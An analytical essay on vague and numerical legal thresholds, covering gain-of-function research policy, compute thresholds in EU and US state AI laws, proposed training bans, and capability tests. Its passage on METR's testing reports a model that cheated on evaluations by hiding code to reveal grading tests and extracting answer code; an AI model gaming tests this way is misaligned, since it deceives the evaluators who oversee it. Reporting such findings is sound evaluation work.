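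Scientists objected that this was far too broad. The ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote to the NIH director on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health". The number of tuberculosis grants suspended supports this objection, because the public argument had mostly been about viruses that could start a pandemic. But it doesn't prove it, since a strain of tuberculosis that resisted more drugs would be a serious danger. NIH also described the pause as temporary, though a suspension can damage a project even if officials later clear it.

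Supporters of a ban had the opposite complaint. The geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that it was "very disappointing" that the promised rules had not appeared. Other critics of the research feared that the administration would impose no meaningful restrictions. Both complaints were fair, because NIH had stopped a good deal of work that might be harmless but did not yet have the permanent rule that was supposed to identify the dangerous work.

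The 2026 policy divided people along similar lines. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM complained that the policy broadly defined categories of research whose loss would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safer facilities and training. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, praised the policy's separate treatment of "potential" cases because no list could cover everything the life sciences might produce.

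In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson also accused opponents of confusing ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example in which the dangerous kind had helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. The challenge is reasonable, and GAO's 2026 review found no broad agreement on how far such research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. But the scientists complained that officials could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, and the treatment of the NIH list gives them some reason to worry. If officials pause everything that might be dangerous, a harmless project can be paused until someone establishes that it is harmless.

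In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all the projects NIH had identified as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency set its own requirements. Agencies had 90 days to create the national review body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as a future change and showed no NIH guidance for it. By then, research that NIH suspended in the summer of 2025 had been on hold for about sixteen months without a decision on whether it was dangerous.

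American policy therefore ran into both sides of the dilemma within a decade. It was too weak under the 2017 framework and too broad after the 2025 order. The wording had changed, but so had the people applying it and what they feared. Officials applying a vague standard risk being blamed for an outbreak if they refer too few projects and for lost treatments if they suspend too many. In 2025 the White House made it very clear that it would rather they suspend too many.

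### Who decides, and what silence means

The three cases differ in how early anyone can judge the change. A British regulator can usually tell from the design of an experiment whether an embryo will belong to one of the first four categories, and the only real doubt is about how mixed embryos will grow. A government planning to flood another country can estimate the area and duration of the flood, though weather is hard to control. American reviewers have the hardest task, because experiments are often meant to discover how large the change will be. A ban on species-altering research would resemble the British case if it depended on which sequences a laboratory meant to edit, and the American case if it depended on what the edited child would be like.

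They also differ in who makes the first decision. Under ENMOD, each government judges its own conduct, and a victim can complain only to experts who cannot vote on the complaint or to the Security Council, where the attacker or its ally may have a veto. British researchers apply to a single regulator before they start. American researchers classify their own projects first, and the 2026 policy lets the national body audit up to a quarter of the projects they judge not to be covered each year. Self-classification is the weakest arrangement in theory, because the person who knows most about a project also has the most to gain from a lenient reading. The audits should help if auditors and researchers mean roughly the same thing by "potential".

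A law may go uninvoked because it deterred everyone, because nobody wanted to do what it forbids, or because people are doing it without consequences. To tell these apart, one needs to know how much people wanted to do the forbidden thing and what happened just below the threshold. For ENMOD, the most likely explanation is that nobody wanted to do what it forbids. The United States stopped its rainmaking in Vietnam in 1972, five years before the treaty opened for signature, and armies have had more reliable ways to cause destruction. The lack of complaints under the treaty is therefore poor evidence that it deterred anyone or that its wording failed. The British law looks similar, because the scientists who had wanted cybrids lost their funding and found an alternative, and neither development had anything to do with the word "predominant".

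It is unclear whether the 2017 framework worked in practice, partly because HHS told other federal bodies, but not the public, how many higher-risk projects it supported. A low count would be a success if many scientists had dropped their plans rather than go through the review, but a failure if agencies had not referred projects that they should have.

The idea that officials would gradually clarify a vague threshold is also largely untested. Hart's account and court practice both rely on a series of decided cases that later applicants can consult. ENMOD has produced no decisions, the British regulator has had almost no cases in which predominance mattered, and NIH suspended its borderline projects without ruling on them. The new American review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations. If it gives reasons as well as totals, researchers may finally be able to learn what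 a vague threshold means from how the body has applied it.

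## Does a compute number escape the dilemma?

A number doesn't need court decisions to give it meaning. Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have used one to decide which AI models to regulate. They count the floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications, that a developer used to train a model. This total is the model's *training compute*, and it exceeds 10²⁶ FLOPs for the largest training runs.

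### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. In a standard "dense" model every parameter takes part in every prediction, which makes the arithmetic easy to estimate. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens therefore needs about

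$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25},$$

which is also the figure Meta published. Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those *N* should include only the parameters in use.

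Compute can also be estimated from the chips used. An annex to guidelines by the European Commission (2025) covers both this approach and the one based on the model's architecture. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and pass 10²⁵ after about eighteen days. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can therefore check the developer's figure.

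Legislators chose training compute mainly for two reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. And developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more compute, so it serves as a proxy for capability. A compute threshold also spares small firms. When the EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

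California wrote similar reasons into its statute, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists points that a state department must consider each year when it reviews the law's definitions. They include whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three, which concern what Diver called transparency and accessibility. It is much less certain how well compute fits the law's purpose.

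There is still some room for argument about which computation to count. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and a drafter has to decide whether that computation counts toward the second model's total. SB 53 counts the original training run and later "material modifications" but doesn't mention the computation used to produce training data. A legislature could settle this by adding a sentence, just as it could define what counts as one genetic change in a plant.

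### The laws as of late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text consolidated on 27 July 2026), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* defines "high impact" as matching or exceeding the most advanced models. The underlying test is therefore one of degree, and the number shifts the burden of proof.

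The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:

1. The company that provides the model notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It may argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.
3. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop once it has told the company. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.
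4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

These routes correct errors in both directions. A company that used 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model can seek an exemption, and the Commission can apply the rules to a small model that turns out to be unusually capable. The Commission can also change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

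A lower compute threshold helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines set this threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or that produce images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier draft proposed 10²², so the Commission raised it tenfold within a few months. The final figure is still only indicative, since a model above it may not be general enough and one below it may be.

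The three American state laws use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ and add a revenue test. The current text of New York's law is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois passed SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
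| Compute test for a "frontier model" | More than 10²⁶, including later training | The same | The same |
| Revenue test for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | The same | The same |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement to file before developing or deploying a model | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
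| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, though Illinois delays this duty until 2028. A company that meets the compute test but not the revenue test has lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting incidents. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could therefore have only these lighter duties, however dangerous its model.

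Both tests changed during the legislative process. New York's law had no revenue test when it was first signed in December 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing overall. The governor signed the present version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A California Assembly committee analysis reports that legislators in that state raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

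Each of these thresholds triggers legal duties, but training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP does not by itself break any of the four laws. New York and Illinois come closest to a ban, because no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company and its offices, owners and contacts, and no official judges the model before accepting the statement. A developer that files the statement and pays its share of the costs may train a model of any size.

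A trigger can tolerate a rough proxy because the consequences of misclassifying a model are comparatively mild. A large developer that wrongly decides New York's law doesn't apply risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but not prison.

### A ban at 10²⁴

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards more powerful AI, has proposed using compute as a real ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. Its main limits are:

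- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run.
- Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start, and inspectors may monitor them.
- Owners must register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.

The last limit supports the others. At the rate assumed earlier, sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could hardly break the main limit with unregistered chips. The same sixteen chips could, however, reach the reporting line of 10²² in about eighteen days.

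A prosecutor would find this ban far easier to apply than one on altering the human species. Training Llama 3.1 took about thirty-eight times the limit, and no expert would need to explain why that was too much. Developers would also know whether a planned training run was legal before they bought any chips.

But the ban would forbid a lot of acceptable work. A company that wanted to train a new model no more capable than Llama 3.1, which people have used since 2024, would probably have to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP unless it had found a much more efficient method. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would allow exemptions for fields such as medical technology. They accepted that the ban would still forbid some acceptable work because they thought the danger was extreme and a higher limit would leave too little margin. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate will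 think the ban forbids too much, even though its limit is clear.

### The same capability for less compute

The opposite fault gets worse with time. Researchers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that costs *C*₀ today will cost

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after *t* years. At a threefold fall each year, a capability that costs 10²⁵ FLOP today costs about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. At sixfold, it costs about 2.8 × 10²³. A limit that was safely below a dangerous capability can therefore end up above it without anyone amending the law or breaking it.

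Researchers disagree widely about the rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five months to fourteen, or from about a fivefold fall each year to a 1.8-fold one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put many different tests of AI on a common scale and estimated a faster fall of about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty.

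Aaron Scher of MIRI found a much faster rate the same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of capability. The median fall across levels was sixteenfold per year, and an average he weighted by judgement was sixtyfold. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

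For each rate, the last column of the table shows how long it would take before a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today fits under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

| Estimate | Fall each year | Cost after two years of a capability that costs 10²⁵ today | Time for a 10²⁶ capability to fit under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
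| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 years |

The higher figures probably overstate how fast developers would progress under a ban. They measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability someone has already reached, and some of those developers trained small models on the output of larger ones. If nobody could train a larger model, that source of progress would shrink. Researchers would also have less compute for testing new methods. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the limit would hold back today's most expensive capabilities for only about four years.

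Scher and colleagues anticipated this, and their draft agreement also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That would cover much of the work on more efficient training. The compute limit is clear, but it would lose its meaning without this much vaguer ban, which brings back a question of degree. Nearly any advance in computer science might make training slightly more efficient, so an official would have to decide which advances were large or direct enough to forbid.

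California's legislators acknowledged the same weakness in SB 53. They found that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation might then be needed. Waiting is reasonable for a law that only requires disclosure, but with a ban, somebody might train the dangerous model before legislators updated the law.

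### What the training total leaves out

A model can also become more capable without any more training. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations, while an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶. The second answer may solve a problem that the first gets wrong, yet the model's training compute is the same in both cases. A company with enough chips can also run thousands of copies at once and keep the best result.

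*Distillation* creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the large model and 5 × 10²⁴ on the small one. The large model exceeds California's threshold. Unless the law also counts the compute used to train the large model, the small one falls below the threshold, and the company could release it without the report that it must publish for a frontier model. An outside developer who bought enough of the large model's output could train a similar model and have no duties under the law.

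New York had tried to close this gap. Its original bill, on the New York State Senate site, defined "knowledge distillation" as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the law as first signed covered a distilled model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The current definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. The original rule would have covered more of the models that matter, but courts would have had to decide how similar the two models' capabilities must be, much as they must compare molecules under the Analogue Act.

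A company's more capable flagship model may use less training compute than its weaker one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably done this with GPT-5, the more capable of the two. OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns than a bigger main training run. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so capability may still generally rise with compute. But such exceptions are a serious problem for a law that makes it a crime to train one model and legal to train the other.

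### When somebody changes an existing model

Most companies fine-tune an existing large model, training it further on their own material, rather than train one from scratch. Lawmakers then have to decide how much further training gives someone new duties, which again requires a threshold of degree.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification leads to a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Officials judge this case by case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). They will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's compute. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can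 interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

A company that fine-tunes a model often doesn't know how much compute the original took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for this case, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the figures. The threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Oddly, this can give a company that doesn't know the original compute a much lower threshold than one that does. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that knows this may add up to 3 × 10²⁵ before it is presumed to become a provider, while a company that cannot find out reaches its threshold at about a ninth of that amount.

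The one-third rule is fairly precise, but it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than the effect on risk. A tiny amount of fine-tuning can remove much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which may greatly increase the risk. Teaching the model an obscure language could take far more compute and leave the risk unchanged. The words "significant change" would classify both cases correctly, while the one-third rule gets both wrong. The Commission can still depart from the rule in a particular case, but companies relying on its FAQ would not expect this, because it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one-third.

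Splitting works easily here if officials treat each modification separately. Suppose that the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that one-third is 10²⁵. Four companies in turn each add 0.9 × 10²⁵ and pass the model on. Together they have added 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than the whole original, but none of them has crossed the threshold. If officials compare each modification with the version that the company received, there is even more room, because each addition raises the limit for the next. The total after *n* steps can approach

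$$C_n = C_0 \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{n},$$

so eight companies could increase the compute nearly tenfold. The Commission's FAQ gives no rule for adding their contributions together, although the Commission could still designate the final model as a systemic risk.

SB 53 deals better with a single developer because its total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) A company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 10²⁵ on fine-tuning reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is above the law's threshold of 10²⁶. If another company had taken the two later steps in Europe, each would have fallen well short of one-third of the original compute.

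But the California rule can fail when different companies carry out the steps. Suppose one company trains and publishes a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an unrelated company adds another 2.5 × 10²⁵. The total passes 10²⁶, so the result looks like a frontier model. However, a "frontier developer" is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train it, and neither company has. On the most natural reading, there would be a frontier model with no frontier developer, though a court might read the definition differently to avoid that result.

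Illinois legislators considered a clause on this problem. It said that a company would not become a frontier developer because an unrelated party modified its model, but that the other party would become one if it met the definition for the modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted the clause, and the final Act does not contain it. Illinois and New York define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which should stop companies from agreeing to divide up a training run. Neither that definition nor the counting rule clearly covers companies that build on one another's work without a shared plan.

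The American laws also contain a threshold of degree, because a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. None of the three statutes defines the phrase. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes this about the Illinois Act. Large developers must instead explain in their published plans how they decide when a model has changed "enough". This lets a company know in advance what it has to report, and in New York it can face a penalty for breaking its own plan. But the company that writes the definition also has the most to gain from making it generous, as with the researchers who classify their own pathogen experiments. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications but don't have to write a plan, so they have no definition to follow.

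### A filter, a moving number or a list of companies

One reply to these objections is that compute should only be a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that a compute threshold is a good way to find models that deserve closer attention, but that regulators should also test a model before deciding which precautions its developer must take. The EU's system already works partly like this, since a company can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

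When the number is used as a filter, lawmakers can set it low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model, because a harmless model that is caught only has to undergo some testing. But they give up most of the certainty. Developers still know whether they will face an examination, but they don't know whether they will pass, and the examiners need a standard that may be as vague as "high impact capabilities". The filter is also more useful for a trigger than for a ban on training. If officials have to test a finished model to learn whether its developer was allowed to create it, the ban comes too late to prevent its creation. They could test unfinished versions during training, although a capability might appear only near the end.

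Another reply is to update the number. The EU has given the Commission the power to do this. California considered letting its Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power before the bill passed. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to make them. California's method is slower, but nobody can change the definition without a public vote in the legislature.

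Whoever holds the power must first decide whether to raise or lower the number, which depends on the law's purpose. If a law is meant to cover the most advanced models, the number should rise as developers use more compute. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be far from the frontier. If a law is meant to cover dangerous models, the number should fall, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. European and Californian officials have instructions to track the state of the art or the frontier, which is mostly a reason to raise the number, but their laws are also meant to prevent serious harm, which may be a reason to lower it.

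A ban based on a compute limit has to lower that limit over time, and the dilemma then reappears in numerical form. If the compute needed for a forbidden capability falls sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to about 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years. One H100 could perform that many operations in about four and a half months. Regulators would have to monitor single chips, and the ban would forbid small university experiments along with whatever it was meant to stop. If they left the limit unchanged, it would permit the capability they wanted to prevent. They would also have to choose a rate of decline when published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so an honest official could easily set the limit wrong by a factor of a thousand within three years.

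In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed the more radical change of regulating companies rather than models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how it guards its models and uses them internally before release, and that a single model's training compute is a poor guide to that risk. The company would have the same duties whether it improved its systems through bigger training runs, longer reasoning or distillation, and it would gain nothing by splitting one training run into several. The revenue tests in the three states already do this in part, and because they count affiliates, a company can't avoid them by dividing itself into subsidiaries.

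Company-based regulation does not cover small developers. It would place no duties on a team that builds something dangerous cheaply, a stranger who modifies a published model, or a thief who steals one. This gap matters more as a given capability gets cheaper. The spending test is also another numerical threshold, so there would be disputes about what counts as research, and some companies would fall just below the line. These faults are tolerable in a law about safety plans, audits and incident reports, since the largest companies currently train the most capable models and can afford to comply. Turning the proposal into a ban is much harder. Hardly anyone wants to forbid companies from having large research budgets, so a ban would still have to specify what those companies may not build.

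## Does a measured capability escape it?

A ban can define the AI systems it forbids by what they can do. A system meets a *capability threshold* when it can do a specified task, such as breaking into a bank's computers without human help, or can do it to a specified standard. Such a threshold refers to the danger itself, so it should fit a law's purpose better than a limit on training compute. It covers a small distilled model that can break into the bank but not an enormous model that can't. It also stays relevant when researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

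The drawback is that somebody has to find out what the system can do. An inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, but a tester measuring an ability has to choose tasks, decide what counts as success and connect the model to the tasks with suitable software. Each choice can change the result.

### Comparison with the best models

A model meets the EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" if it at least matches the most advanced models, so the threshold moves whenever the best models improve. Suppose the best model scores 60 on some scale this year and 80 next year. A model that scores 60 meets the test this year but fails it next year, although its capabilities haven't changed. If a score of 60 is enough to help someone make a nerve agent, the model remains just as dangerous. And if the best models scored 10 and could hurt nobody, a model scoring 10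 would still meet the test. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to danger, but it is a reliable way to identify the leading models, which is useful for a trigger that makes leading companies test their models.

It would work even worse as a ban. A law against matching the most advanced models would stop competitors from catching up with products already on sale. A law against going "substantially beyond" them would permit splitting, because each lawful model becomes part of the comparison for the next. If courts treated a 10 per cent improvement as insubstantial, the ceiling after *n* models would be

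$$C_n = C_0 \times 1.1^{\,n},$$

which is more than double the original after eight models. Comparing every new model with the best one on a stated date would prevent this, as it did in the middle reading of the species ban. The remedy is more practical here, since an agency can store a copy of a model and test it again years later.

### Three results for one model

Even when a threshold is an exact number, officials can be unsure whether a model has crossed it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, had this difficulty in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time.

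GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests used to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR could count such attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out.

Suppose a law forbids any model with a horizon above 40 hours. The table shows how it would apply to METR's three results. In the last two columns, a court looks at the whole 95 per cent confidence interval.

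| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon (interval) | Verdict on the estimate alone | If a prosecutor must prove a horizon above 40 | If the developer must prove that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, but only just |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Forbidden | Lawful | Forbidden |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Forbidden | Doubtful, since METR's tasks cannot measure so high reliably | Forbidden |

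METR normally counts cheating as failure, and under that rule the model would be lawful. But METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

How to score cheating depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to stop AI systems from replacing human researchers, cheating should count as failure, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the research. If the law is meant to stop systems that get around human controls, cheating is some of the best evidence available, and counting it as failure would make the more devious model look safer.

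The limit of 40 hours is not vague, and a legislature could remove much of the doubt by stating how to score cheating. But METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An agency would have to specify those too, and a company could then train its models to do whatever the official test rewarded.

METR could not measure the model's capability exactly, but it did not believe that the model reached OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Experts can therefore sometimes agree that a model is well short of a threshold even when they can't measure how far short.

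### Two test programs

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to Sol.

The lower score comes from a Standard harness, in which the model selects notes to carry forward. The higher score comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If a law forbade scores above 80 per cent, Astra would be legal at every setting in the Standard harness and illegal at every setting in the other. If the limit were 50 per cent, Astra's legality would depend on reasoning effort even within the Standard harness, where it scored 38.6 per cent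 at medium effort and 54.8 per cent at high.

ARC Prize publishes the Standard harness score to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other score to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily people confuse the two. A widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

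The higher score is more relevant to a law about danger, since customers will presumably use the better software. But nobody knows how good the best possible software is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that two changes to the test setup tripled the company's scores. A company could therefore release a lawful model, and an outsider could push it over the limit a month later by writing a better harness, without retraining the model.

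### OpenAI's own threshold

AI companies already apply capability thresholds to themselves. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

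For cyberattacks, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no person helping, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the system's makers don't yet know about.)
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

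The definition contains several thresholds of degree, including "many", "hardened" and "novel". An early critic thought OpenAI's levels had both faults in the dilemma. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High level for cyberattacks "pretty vague" and the Critical level "extremely high".

A model nevertheless reached the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. The company tightened its security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that used Astra without meeting the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later.

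When OpenAI released Astra, it initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Crossing the threshold therefore triggered delays and precautions, and OpenAI itself decided when the precautions were good enough.

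OpenAI seems to have read its definition cautiously. In expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. It also found two previously unknown flaws during a test built from known vulnerabilities in V8, software that runs code in web browsers. The results are alarming, but a defence lawyer could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI had little to lose by reading the definition cautiously, because it could still release the model. If crossing the threshold had made Astra illegal, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue about the word "many".

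The company also controls the definition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The revision might well be an improvement, since most of the framework dated from 2023. But the company can rewrite a threshold just as it begins to bind, which someone subject to a law cannot do.

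Anthropic's 2026 system cards also use the word "novel". They separate two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 and CB-2, partly by whether a weapon is novel. Anyone applying this distinction has to decide how much a known pathogen must change to count as a novel weapon, much as courts have to decide when one drug resembles another.

### Proposed bans on superintelligence

Several proposals would ban superintelligence, roughly meaning AI far more capable than people. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The letter described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That definition was precise enough for a public appeal, but a criminal law would need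 to define "significantly" and "essentially all".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Individuals who broke it could face up to twenty years in prison, and a court could order a company to dissolve. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, published after the November elections, reports that both versions of the bill were still in committee.

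Descriptions of what the bill forbids differ:

- Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which draws on the bill's official summary, describes a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers systems that people could easily modify to do so.
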